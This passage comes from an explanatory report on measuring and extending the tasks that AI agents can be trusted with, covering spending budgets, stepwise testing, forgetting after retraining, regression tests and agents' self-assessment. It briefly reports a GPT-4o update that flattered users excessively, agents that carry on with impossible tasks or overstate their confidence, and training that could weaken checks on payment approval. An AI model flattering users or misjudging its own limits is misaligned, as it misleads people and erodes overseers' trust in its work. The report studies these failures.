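Longer reasoning can work in a similar way within one attempt, for example when a model tries an approach, finds a problem and starts again. The model has to check its own work, so the gain depends on whether it can detect its mistakes.

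### The limits of a bigger budget

METR (2026) proposed measuring the benefit of extra spending on an agent by its expenditure horizon, the budget at which the agent makes as much progress on a problem as people would for the same money. The agent makes more progress than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible on eight graphics processors. Contestants had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that a further 1% improvement would cost humans about $2,500, based on interviews with two contestants and a language model's estimates of the work involved. It then gave six models up to $10,000 each, including the cost of running experiments, to improve on a record from March 2026.

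The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a speedup of about 1.5%. GPT-5.5 had a speedup of about 1% and a horizon of $2,300. At METR's estimated rate, people would have achieved a speedup of about 4% for $10,000.

METR suggests that a firm can't keep an agent's early advantage by running it many times on a small budget, because an agent can find only certain kinds of improvement and a second run mostly repeats the first. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of the program, most of them small adjustments to the same few settings.

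The agents also had trouble measuring their progress, because training times vary from run to run and the best of many measured times is often just lucky. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to reduce training time during their runs, but the gains disappeared when METR timed their final programs again. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 60% of Claude Opus 4.8's gains that held up when retimed, and half of GPT-5.5's. He rejected some changes as brittle because they worked only for this exact target.

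The dollar figures are rough. Claude Opus 4.8's horizon would be $120 if people needed only $1,000 for each 1%, and $14,400 if they needed $10,000. METR also thinks its scaffold wasted money on experiments, although it doubts that a cheaper one would have produced a much larger speedup. The figures come from single runs on one heavily optimised problem, and stronger models have come out since.

Money is less of a constraint on ordinary tasks. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that leading models cost roughly 3% of what a person would when they complete tasks at their 50% time horizon. A firm could therefore run about 33 attempts for the price of one employee's work, if it had a cheap and accurate way to check them.

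### Stating the conditions

A usable claim about an agent therefore has to name its tools, instructions and budget. One about the office agent might be that it reconciles domestic expense claims correctly 95% of the time when it has the receipt scanner, the current version of the firm's expenses skill, and up to three attempts checked against the card statement.

Testers find the budget the hardest condition to set. METR (2026) says they can report either the score at a high level of spending or the spending needed to reach a fixed score. The first option works if performance levels off, as it did by 500,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) per task in METR's 2024 study. If performance keeps rising, testers have no natural place to stop. Spending also complicates comparisons over time. Ord warns that if the cost of running agents grows faster than their time horizons, part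 of the apparent progress comes from spending more.

A failed test may also reflect poor elicitation, meaning that the testers didn't find the prompts, tools or instructions that would have let the model succeed. Anyone who tested the flood task without the skill would have concluded that it was far outside every agent's envelope. That would have been true of the agents as they stood, but it stopped being true once they were given a page or two of instructions.

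A firm deciding which tasks to hand over next week should test the agent as it stands. A safety evaluator who wants to know whether a model could do something dangerous has to allow for someone else using a better scaffold, so METR recommended adding a safety margin. An average gain over many tasks, such as METR's own 8 points, is a poor guide to the margin needed for any one of them. In SkillsBench, written skills raised the average success rate on one task, detecting intrusions in a computer network, from zero to 81.5%.

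## Extending the tested region and re-testing after changes

Managers who hand work to an agent cannot see its true envelope, so they can act only on the tested region, the tasks for which someone has gathered enough evidence. Testing new tasks extends that region, and changing the agent invalidates parts of it.

### Small steps in flight testing

Aircraft engineers have worked on the same problem since the 1930s. One danger they test for is flutter, a vibration of the wings or tail that draws energy from the airflow and can break the structure. Damping measures how quickly a vibration dies away, and flutter begins when damping falls to zero.

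*A Historical Overview of Flight Flutter Testing* (Kehoe, 1995) describes the usual procedure. The crew flies at a steady speed, shakes the aircraft and measures the damping. Engineers plot damping against speed, extend the trend to the next planned speed, and use the prediction to decide whether to fly that fast. The F-14 fighter needed 489 of these shaking tests to clear its basic envelope.

Kehoe calls the extrapolation "questionable" because damping doesn't always follow a straight line, and an aircraft can go from stable to unstable within a few knots. When the US Air Force tested a KC-135 with winglets, damping fell gradually and the crew stopped in time. Kehoe doubts that the method would give enough warning of a sudden drop between two test points.

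A test can also be too gentle to reveal a problem. In 1986, testers checked a small aircraft, the Transavia PL-12, for flutter by moving its controls sharply and flying it through ordinary turbulence, and found none. On a later flight in rough weather, its rudder and tail boom shook violently. An office agent that has passed its tests on neat receipts might similarly fail on blurred photographs of them.

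NASA is testing its X-59, an experimental supersonic aircraft, in steps. After the first flight in October 2025, technicians removed the engine and more than 70 panels for inspection. NASA therefore planned to begin the second flight at a speed and altitude the aircraft had already flown, to confirm it still behaved as expected (NASA, 2026). The pilot would then go from about 230 mph at 12,000 feet to 260 mph at 20,000 feet.

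By late April the X-59 had made nine flights and reached Mach 0.95, according to Lockheed Martin's *X-59 is Soaring Through Envelope Expansion* (2026). It reached its target of Mach 1.4 at 55,000 feet on 12 June (date from Aviation Week's *NASA X-59 Flies At Mach 1.4 ‘Mission Conditions’*, 2026). But reaching that target didn't establish how the aircraft would perform at every lower speed and altitude. Much of the remaining work has been to check the rest of the envelope, including low, slow flight, according to dpa-AFX's *NASA's Quiet Supersonic Plane Builds Momentum Through 25th Flight*.

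### A rule for the next step

In *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) turned this kind of cautious expansion into an algorithm, SafeOpt. The goal is to find the best of many options without ever trying one whose value is below a safety threshold, h. A doctor adjusting electrical stimulation of a patient's spine faces this problem, since a bad setting may cause pain.

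The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. It starts from a "seed set" of options that are known to be safe.
2. It uses the results so far to calculate a lower confidence bound, ℓ(x), on the value of each safe option x.
3. It adds any untested option x′ that is close enough to a safe one to meet the condition below.
4. It tests the most uncertain safe option among those that might be the best or might help to enlarge the safe set.

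The condition in step 3 is

ℓ(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h

where d(x, x′) is the distance between the two options and L is the fastest rate at which the value can change with distance. In other words, the algorithm takes the most pessimistic value for the tested option, subtracts the largest possible drop on the way to the new one, and checks that the result is still above the threshold.

For an agent, the value is the success rate, h is the reliability threshold θ, and we can use the difference in task length as the distance. Suppose tests show with 95% confidence that the office agent succeeds on at least 97% of ten-minute tasks. We assume that its success rate falls by at most 2 percentage points for each further ten minutes, so L is 0.2 points per minute. With a threshold of 90%, a task of t minutes qualifies if

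97 − 0.2 (t − 10) ≥ 90

The agent can lose 7 points before it reaches the threshold. Tasks would have to be at least 35 minutes longer to cause that drop, so the region extends to 45-minute tasks. The firm can then test tasks of that length and apply the rule again.

| Task length tested | Successes | Lower bound on success rate | Region extends to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 99 of 99 | 97% | 45 minutes |
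| 45 minutes | 270 of 280 | 94% | 65 minutes |
| 65 minutes | 420 of 450 | 91% | 70 minutes |

The steps get shorter and require more trials as the success rate approaches the threshold. In the last round, the firm runs 450 trials to gain five minutes.

Each bound in the table has a 5% chance of being too high, so the chance that at least one of the three is wrong could be as high as 15%. SafeOpt uses wider margins so that all its bounds hold at the same time with a chosen probability. If its assumptions are correct, then with that probability it will never test an unsafe option and will eventually find one close to the best it can safely reach.

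"Safe" has a weaker meaning here than in flight testing, because an agent that meets a 90% threshold can still get one job in ten wrong. The rule limits how often the agent fails, but not how much damage a failure does.

In simulations, Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler method that always tested whichever safe option might have the highest value. The simpler method sometimes got stuck because it skipped options that were barely safe, even though testing them would have shown that their neighbours were safe too. A firm can make the same mistake if it gives its agent only the work the agent does best. To extend the tested region, the firm has to test tasks near the edge.

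### When ability isn't smooth

The 45-minute limit depends on the assumption that success falls by at most 2 points per ten minutes. Suppose most of the firm's tasks over half an hour involve foreign currency, which the agent handles badly, and its success rate on these longer tasks drops to 60%. The rule would still admit 45-minute tasks, and the agent would get four in ten of them wrong. More trials on ten-minute tasks would raise the lower bound, which would raise the limit further.

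Sui and colleagues call the problem "hopeless" without some assumption about the function. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) notes that L is critical to safety and typically unknown. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) points out that some popular variants of SafeOpt leave L out. These variants rely on a statistical model's confidence bounds at untested points, but the bounds still depend on assumptions about how smooth the function is.

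The distance between a new task and the tasks an agent has been tested on is also hard to measure. Task length is a crude measure, and nobody knows how fast the agent's success rate falls as a task demands more of each ability.

SafeOpt also can't reach a safe area that is separated from its starting set by unsafe options. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) describes the case where the best option lies in such an area. Portuguese letters, on which the office agent has a 97% success rate, may be in one too, if every chain of gradually changing tasks from invoices to letters includes one the agent does badly.

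An office can usually test an agent outside its safe region without much risk. Unlike a test pilot, who has to fly a real aircraft, a bookkeeper can run the agent on a copy of the ledger. So a firm can use the smoothness rule to choose what to test next and wait for direct evidence before it relies on the agent.

A short trial on each new kind of task is enough to find a steep drop in reliability. If the agent's true success rate is 60%, it has only a 0.6% chance of getting ten 45-minute jobs in a row right. Ten successes would therefore rule out a success rate that low, though they wouldn't establish one of 90%.

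The firm can then give the agent more independence while a person checks its work. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes a separate level of autonomy for each skill, from only observing to doing the work while a person steps in for exceptions. Moving up a level depends partly on the agent's correction rate, the share of recent outputs that a person had to correct. This rate must be lower than it was three batches of work earlier. If it later rises above a set limit, the skill automatically drops to a lower level.

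This requires no assumption about how close two tasks are, because success with invoices doesn't promote the agent on expense claims. But the correction rate can also fall because the reviewer has stopped looking carefully, as the proposal notes. A firm can check for this by planting a few known errors and counting how many the reviewer catches.

### How an agent loses abilities

Training can remove abilities as well as add them, so an agent may later fail at tasks it passed in testing. Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp fall in a model's performance on earlier tasks after it trains on new ones. Researchers have known about it since at least 1989.

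Training a model on new tasks can make it worse at earlier ones because the model uses many of the same weights for both. Training changes the weights to reduce errors on the new examples, and *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) explains that this can overwrite weights that earlier tasks depend on. If the training data contains nothing from those tasks, nothing in the process corrects the damage.

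*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) notes that the losses can extend beyond skills to a model's robustness and safety behaviour. Training that makes an office agent better at expense claims could also make it less careful about checking that someone has approved a payment.

The type of training matters. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns by imitating worked examples, while in reinforcement learning it learns from its own attempts. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small Qwen model on maths, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. They ran dozens of versions of each method to compare models that had learned the new task equally well.

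As the models improved at the new task, their scores on unrelated tests hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell substantially with supervised fine-tuning. The difference was largest in maths, where even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp drop in those scores.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that they could predict the amount of forgetting from how much the training had changed the model's answers on the new task. They measured this change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

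KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y) log [ π₀(y) / π(y) ]

Here π₀(y) is the probability that the original model gives answer y, π(y) is the probability after training, and the sum covers all possible answers. The divergence is zero if training has not changed these probabilities, and large if it has made the original model's answers very unlikely.

Suppose the office agent has to enter the date of an invoice in a ledger that accepts two formats. Training by either method could raise the agent's accuracy from 90% to 99%.

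| Answer | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, written as "1 March 2026" | 60% | 66% | 1% |
| Correct, written as "2026-03-01" | 30% | 33% | 98% |
| Wrong | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| KL divergence | 0 | 0.14 | 2.33 |

Reinforcement learning rewards both formats, so the agent can make fewer mistakes while still using the format it usually used before training. The worked examples for supervised fine-tuning all happen to use the second format, so the agent also has to switch from the first. For the same gain in accuracy, the divergence is 16 times as large with supervised fine-tuning as with reinforcement learning.

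The researchers tested this explanation on a small network that classified handwritten digits as odd or even. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for a "4". When they chose training labels that changed the network's existing answers as little as possible, supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in this experiment and 71% in the language models.

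Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning, using Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic. They attribute this to training on the model's own outputs. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) examined the internal circuits of a small Qwen model trained on science questions. With reinforcement learning, the model kept more of these circuits but learned the new task more slowly, and KL divergence didn't fully predict what it forgot.

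The studies all found that reinforcement learning tends to cause less forgetting, but they used small models and mostly used short questions to test what the models remembered. Agents may forget more. For example, the agent described earlier that practised household chores became much worse at laboratory tasks.

Developers can reduce forgetting by replay, mixing examples of earlier work into the new training. According to *Forgetting in Language Models*, replaying some of the original training data greatly reduces forgetting and lets developers train quickly. Without replay, they would have to make smaller changes over many more steps. If they don't have the original data, they can have the unmodified model generate examples. The developers of Jupiter-N used both kinds of replay (*Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026)). A firm that rents a model usually doesn't know what data its developer replayed,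 and that data is unlikely to include the firm's invoices.

### When an update makes things worse

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. The share of its programs that ran without edits fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the newer version wrapped its code in formatting marks.

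A programmer could easily delete those marks, so they don't show that the model had become worse at programming. But a scaffold that ran the answers directly would have stopped working. An agent's envelope can shrink because the software around it can't handle a new model's output, even if the new model is just as capable.

Developers also miss changes they don't test for. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had started to flatter users excessively. The update had done well in the company's tests before release, but none of them specifically measured flattery.

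These models are old, and large drops in basic skills are probably rarer now, but smaller drops still matter when the threshold is strict. If an update lowers the success rate on invoice copying from 99% to 97%, the firm gets three times as many errors, and if the threshold is 98%, invoice copying is no longer in the envelope.

### Which evidence survives

Pan and colleagues argue that evidence of an agent's reliability is no longer valid once its model, its tools or the documents it uses change. They recommend recording every change to the system, including changes to prompts and workflows, and re-testing the parts it affects.

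| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| A new version of the expenses skill | Expense claims |
| A new document scanner | Every task with scanned documents, and a sample of the others |
| A new version of the model | The whole tested region |
| A new supplier with an unusual invoice layout | Copying that supplier's invoices |

A change can affect tasks that seem unrelated to it. An agent chooses the right skill less often when it has more to choose from, so adding twenty skills for the sales team could make it worse at bookkeeping. The firm should therefore also test a sample of seemingly unrelated tasks.

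In the last row, the agent hasn't changed, but its working conditions have. For robots, Bensalem and colleagues treat every safety guarantee as void outside the certified conditions, even if the robot is physically capable of the job. Their system then cuts back the plan or hands control to a person. An office could do something similar by sending invoices with an unfamiliar layout to a bookkeeper until someone has tested the agent on them.

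After the model changes, the old success rates are no longer evidence about the agent in use, but the firm can reuse the test cases and answer keys. The old results also give it a standard for the new version to meet. If the developer lets customers stay on a fixed version of the model, the firm can keep using the old one until it finishes testing.

### Designing a regression test

A regression test checks whether a system can still do what it could do before a change. The firm runs the new version on cases from the tested region, under the same conditions as before, and counts the failures. It must decide beforehand how many failures count as a warning.

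Suppose years of records show that the old version copied 99% of invoices correctly, and the firm wants to know whether the new version's success rate has fallen to 97%.

| Test runs | Failures that trigger a warning | Chance of a false alarm if the rate is still 99% | Chance of a warning if the rate is 97% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 or more | 18% | 46% |
| 100 | 3 or more | 8% | 58% |
| 262 | 6 or more | 5% | 80% |
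| 500 | 10 or more | 3% | 93% |

The firm needs about 260 runs to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If it also has to measure the old version's success rate, it needs about 600 runs of each version. Large drops are much easier to detect. If the success rate fell to 80%, a warning triggered by two or more failures in 20 runs would catch it 93% of the time.

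It is therefore sensible to run a short test on every task after each update, which will catch anything that has broken, and to save the long tests for tasks where a small rise in errors would matter a lot. A firm that tests 50 kinds of task with a 5% false alarm rate should expect two or three false alarms. Repeating each failed test with fresh cases would remove nearly all of them, but a task whose success rate had really fallen to 97% would then fail both tests only 64% of the time.

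The firm learns more if it runs both versions on the same invoices, since neither version can then get an easier set. Suppose the old version fails on 3 of 300 and the new one on 11, with two failures in common. The new version then fails on nine invoices that the old one handled correctly, and handles one that the old one got wrong. If the versions were equally good, a result at least this bad for the new one would occur only about 1% of the time. The firm can also examine the nine new failures for a shared cause.

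Re-tests should compare each new version with the original standard as well as with the previous version. Five updates that each lower the success rate by half a percentage point would take it from 99% to 96.5%, but tests that compare each version only with the one before would probably miss every drop.

### Driverless cars, city by city

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, expands its service in stages, much like a flight test programme. In a new city, it usually starts with testing and rides for employees, then gradually lets in the public, according to Asianet Newsable's *Waymo Scales Toward 1 Million Weekly Rides After California Approval For Expansion* (2026).

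In February 2026, Waymo opened in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando to selected people who had downloaded its app, bringing its service to ten metropolitan areas (SVDaily, *Waymo Launches in Four New Cities*, 2026). On 2 September it began admitting riders in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, for a total of 14 cities (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). On 14 October it opened to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, and added San Antonio's airport (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026). Later that month, it added nearly 250 square miles across five areas within a week (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026).

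These steps reduce risk in different ways. Adding streets or an airport gives the car new conditions to handle, while inviting more riders in the same area mostly increases the number of trips. Starting with few riders therefore reduces the harm from a fault that testing missed. A firm could likewise start its agent on ten expense claims a week.

A new vehicle also changes the system under test. In August, Waymo made its new Ojai van available to all riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles (Washenko, 2026, *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*). Waymo already had a service in those cities, so if the vans had caused problems there, it could have ruled out unfamiliar streets as the cause.

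The criteria for moving to the next stage are less clear. In California, Waymo needs approval from the state's Public Utilities Commission, which in August allowed it to expand around San Francisco and Los Angeles and to launch in Sacramento and San Diego. The company said its rollout there would be "gradual and guided by our safety framework". The statement includes no crash rate or other figure that an outsider could check.

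Waymo took nearly eight months after inviting its first riders in San Antonio to open the service to everyone there, but six weeks in San Diego and Tampa. The faster pace could mean that Waymo needed less local evidence as its experience grew, or that it was in more of a hurry, since it aims to double its 500,000 paid rides a week.

Waymo's cars had driven over 200 million miles without a driver by February. If a given type of accident had never happened in those miles, the 3/n rule would put its rate below 1.5 per 100 million miles. But that bound applies only to the mix of roads, weather, vehicles and software in those miles. Miles driven in Phoenix are good evidence about wide, dry roads in another city but weak evidence about snow in Denver.

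## Whether an agent can tell that a task is beyond it

If an agent could recognise its own limits, a firm could give it mixed work without first finding those limits. The office agent would get the whole mailbox, do the jobs it can and hand the rest to a bookkeeper. Pan and colleagues argue that a system behaves reliably when it notices a gap in its reasoning and passes the case to a person, although a test that counts only completed tasks would score this as a failure.

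### Handing back part of the work

Suppose the office agent receives 100 mixed jobs and would fail 20 of them. It hands back 30, including 16 that it would have failed. It then fails 4 of the 70 it keeps, so its success rate on those is 94%, compared with 80% if it had kept everything. However, a bookkeeper has to do the 30 jobs it hands back, including 14 that the agent would have got right.

In selective acceptance, an agent keeps some tasks and hands back the rest. Coverage is the share of tasks it keeps, and the error rate among accepted tasks is the share of those it fails. If an agent keeps 70 of 100 tasks and fails 4 of them, its coverage is 70% and its error rate is 5.7%. Handing back more tasks lowers both.

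| Jobs handed back | Failures among them | Coverage | Error among accepted tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 20% |
| 10 | 8 | 90% | 13.3% |
| 30 | 16 | 70% | 5.7% |
| 50 | 19 | 50% | 2% |

Handing back the first ten jobs prevents eight failures, but handing back 50 instead of 30 prevents only three more. Whether the extra 20 are worth handing back depends on what the bookkeeper's time costs.

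Calibration isn't enough to identify the jobs an agent will fail. If the well-calibrated agent described earlier reports 80% confidence in every job, the firm can't use a confidence cut-off to choose which jobs to take back, because they all fall on the same side of it. If the firm picks 30 at random instead, about six of them will be jobs the agent would have failed, and the agent will still fail a fifth of the rest.

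The firm needs discrimination, and the next table shows how much. The table assumes that the confidence scores of successes and failures follow two bell curves of equal width, and that the agent hands back the 30 jobs it is least confident about.

| Discrimination | Failures among the 30 handed back | Success rate on the 70 kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (chance) | 6 | 80% |
| 0.6 | 8 | 83% |
| 0.7 | 10 | 86% |
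| 0.8 | 13 | 90% |
| 0.9 | 16 | 94% |

The original example therefore needs a discrimination of about 0.9, which is high compared with the results of experiments on agents. Even then, 94% is an average over all the claims the agent keeps. The four remaining failures could all be foreign-currency claims that the agent confidently gets wrong every time, and those claims would still be outside its envelope.

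### Asking the agent

The simplest way to get a confidence score from an agent is to ask for one. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that language models could predict which questions they would answer correctly. Those models are long out of date, and success on a job with dozens of steps is harder to predict than success on a single question.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict their success on 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting them. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve.

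The researchers then offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, with a $1 reward for success and a $1 penalty for failure. They chose contracts that the model had a 50% chance of being able to complete. Accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while accepting only those the model could complete would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures to accept only about half of the contracts, which raised its profits. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even.

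Claude Sonnet 3.5 earned more because it had become more cautious, not because it had become better at telling which contracts it could complete. So calibration matters when the agent sets the cut-off for accepting work. If the firm sets the cut-off from records of past jobs, the agent's overconfidence does much less harm, because only the order of its confidence scores matters.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three later models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which require changes to several files of a program. A separate agent, built on the same model as the one doing the work, estimated the chance of success before and after the work. In a third version, the researchers told the estimating agent to look for bugs in the finished work before estimating.

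| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Predicted after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Predicted after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Discrimination before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Discrimination after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Discrimination after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

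Every prediction in the table is too high. Seeing the finished work didn't improve the estimates and may have made them worse. In one case, an agent gave a 45% chance of success beforehand because the task depended on the exact name of a browser setting. After seeing a plausible solution, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the solution failed. The differences in discrimination are uncertain because 100 tasks are too few to measure discrimination well. The 95% interval for GPT-5.2-Codex's discrimination before the work runs from 0.50 to 0.75.

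Kaddour and colleagues also rescaled GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates statistically, which cut the calibration gap from 42 percentage points to 1. Rescaling doesn't change the order of the estimates, so discrimination stayed at 0.58. The rescaled estimates are almost perfectly calibrated but nearly useless for separating the tasks the agent will complete from those it won't.

### Asking partway through

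An agent that could tell halfway through a task that it would fail could stop early. When Kaddour and colleagues asked agents to estimate their chance of success during the work, the estimates dropped as the work went on, but this did little to predict the outcome. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which is below its actual success rate. It fell slightly more on tasks it completed successfully than on tasks it failed.

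Barkan and colleagues found the opposite trend on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an easier set of programming problems. They asked for an estimate after every action, and all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Models trained to reason at length did no better than the others, although the researchers had expected them to. The two studies might disagree because Barkan and colleagues questioned the agent doing the work rather than a separate one, but the studies also used different models.

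In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) suggest why early estimates are poor. They gave five open models hard questions, most of which required long web searches, and asked for a confidence score at every step. Average discrimination was about 0.60 halfway through the work and still below 0.70 at 90%, then rose to 0.85 at the end. The agents often abandoned one line of search for another, more than eight times per run on one benchmark, so an estimate made halfway through often applied to an approach that the agent was about to drop.

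Changing course is harder when earlier actions have altered files. On a set of command-line tasks, three of the models had a discrimination of 0.66 to 0.78 halfway through, which supports this explanation.

A discrimination of 0.85 is enough to be useful. When Li and colleagues treated any final confidence below 90% as a warning, they caught 76% of failures, and 88% of the warnings were correct. The agents failed about 62% of the questions. With this rule, an agent given 100 such questions would hand back about 54 and keep 46. It would get about two thirds of those 46 right, compared with 38% of all 100, which is a large improvement but still far short of a 95% threshold.

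The researchers also used the final score to decide when an agent should start over, with a warning that its previous answer was probably wrong. For a similar number of steps, this raised accuracy more than having the agent stop and rethink partway through.

These final scores were much more informative than those in Kaddour's experiment. One possible reason is that a web agent can check its answer against each clue in the question, whereas Kaddour's reviewers could read the program but not run it. Princeton's discrimination results mostly fall between the two.

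### Evidence besides stated confidence

Another method is to run the task several times and compare the results. If eight attempts at the expense claims give eight different totals, at least seven are wrong. Li and colleagues tried this with two of their models. The best measures of agreement had a discrimination of 0.78 to 0.86, but they beat the final confidence score from a single attempt only on a set of expert exam questions. They also required eight times as many attempts. Agreement is better at exposing an erratic agent than a patchy one, which may produce the same wrong total eight times.

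A model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it works, also contain information about whether it will succeed. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) used these activations to predict success on three kinds of programming task, and did better than methods based on the model's output. Their approach requires no extra attempts at the task, but a firm that rents a model usually can't see its activations.

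*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) bases its confidence estimates on records of past tasks. It tested them on AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps and a failed attempt can show no obvious errors. The estimates scored 0.86 on discrimination, which measures how well they separate successes from failures, compared with an average of 0.72 for the confidence agents stated. They generally improved as more records were added. But a firm using this method has to record which past tasks succeeded, and that is much of the work of mapping the capability envelope, which self-knowledge was supposed to make unnecessary.

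### Missing tools and missing skills

Some tasks are beyond an agent because it lacks a tool, which should be easier for it to notice than a lack of skill. The office agent, for example, could check its list of tools and find that none of them can open a filing cabinet.

Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, tested whether agents recognize impossible tasks. They ran three strong models on ordinary tasks, found the tools that every successful run had used, and removed them, which produced 1,036 altered tasks. Human reviewers checked 283 of these and judged about 95% to be impossible. The researchers then told nine models to reply "STOP" if the necessary tools were missing. The rate at which models carried on anyway ranged from 23.5% for GPT-5.5 to 73.9% for the worst model. Models used two to five times as many tokens when they carried on as when they stopped.

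The rate fell to as low as 2.6% when one model planned the task and another carried it out, perhaps because planning forces a model to list what the task requires before starting. But a planner that refused every task would score 0%, so a firm would also need to know how often the planner refuses possible tasks.

Some of the study's figures contradict each other. The number of impossible tasks each model completed correctly, possibly from memory of the public benchmarks, is identical to the number of tasks on which it carried on. If these counts are right, carrying on always led to a correct answer, but the study also gives figures for the cost of failed runs.

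Even a reliable check for missing tools wouldn't help with the expense claims, because the agent has every tool it needs for those and still gets three in ten wrong.

Agents may also fail to act on what they notice. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) found that agents rarely stopped using a source after judging it useless. The models in Barkan's contract experiment did act in line with their stated confidence, but the researchers had asked them for an explicit decision each time. A scaffold could likewise require the agent to choose between continuing and handing the task back, and then enforce the choice.

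### Rewards for finishing

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an agent little reason to hand back a task it will probably fail. If a correct result gets a reward of 1 and anything else gets 0, an attempt with a 5% chance of success has an expected reward of 0.05, while handing the task back always gets 0. Under GRPO, when some attempts in a group succeed, handing back gets the same negative advantage as failing. When none succeed, every advantage is zero, so the model doesn't learn to hand the task back then either.

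In trained abstention, a developer teaches a model to decline tasks that it would probably fail. One way is to penalise failure. If success earns 1, failure costs c and handing back earns 0, an attempt is worthwhile only if

p − (1 − p)c > 0, or p > c / (1 + c)

In Barkan's contracts, a failure loses as much as a success earns (c = 1), so a model should accept a contract if its chance of success is above 50%. For a threshold of 95%, c has to be 19, so one wrong job loses as much as 19 correct ones earn. The penalty can't give an agent the ability to tell which jobs it will get right. If an agent has an 80% chance on every job and can't tell the jobs apart, it should hand back all of them under this penalty.

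Given the arithmetic, rewards for completion plausibly discourage stopping, but there is little direct evidence of this. Cheng and colleagues found that the largest Llama 3.1 model carried on with impossible tasks more often than a smaller one. They suggest that the largest model's training rewarded continuing over refusing, but they didn't test this. In the Qwen3.5 family, however, larger models stopped more often.

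Training can also target the confidence score itself. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on ALFWorld's simulated household chores. At every step, the model stated its confidence, c, that it would eventually succeed. When the attempt ended, the outcome, Y, was 1 for success or 0 for failure, and the reward for each step included

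1 − (c − Y)²

If the true chance of success is p, the average reward is highest when c equals p, so the model gains nothing by overstating or understating its confidence.

Across four versions of this training, the calibration gap fell from 42 percentage points to between 5 and 12. Much of this improvement came from the model learning that failure was common, as its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Always guessing the average success rate would have closed the gap almost completely. Discrimination in the first three steps improved less, from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. The model still completed about 20% of the chores, so the better calibration didn't come from doing worse at them.

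Training made the model better at recognising early which chores it would fail, but not at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same chore. (In a second game, TextWorld, it did improve at this during the first few steps.) A firm that wants work handed back before the agent starts needs the agent to recognise hopeless tasks early. But although the trained model reached its judgement sooner, it was not noticeably better at sorting whole tasks. When Hathidara kept only the half of the chores with the highest early confidence, the model completed 36% of them before training and 35% to 36% afterwards. The experiments used small models and text games, with one training run for each version, so larger agents may learn more.

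### Learning when to involve a person

Handing a task back isn't always worthwhile, even when the agent is likely to fail. If a receipt is too blurred to read, the bookkeeper may do no better. A system that learns to defer uses records of both the agent's and the person's results, and passes a case on only when the person is likely to do enough better to justify involving them. If the agent gets 70% of expense claims right and the bookkeeper 98%, deferring prevents 28 errors per hundred claims. If they get 40% and 45% of the blurred receipts right, deferring prevents only five errors per hundred receipts.

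Competence-aware systems learn instead from how a person reacts to their work. In *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (2020), Basich, Svegliato and colleagues gave a simulated delivery robot four levels of autonomy. A person could do the action, approve it beforehand, watch and step in if necessary, or leave the robot alone. The robot learned how often the person approved, refused or took over in each situation. It then chose the level with the lowest expected cost, including the cost of the person's help.

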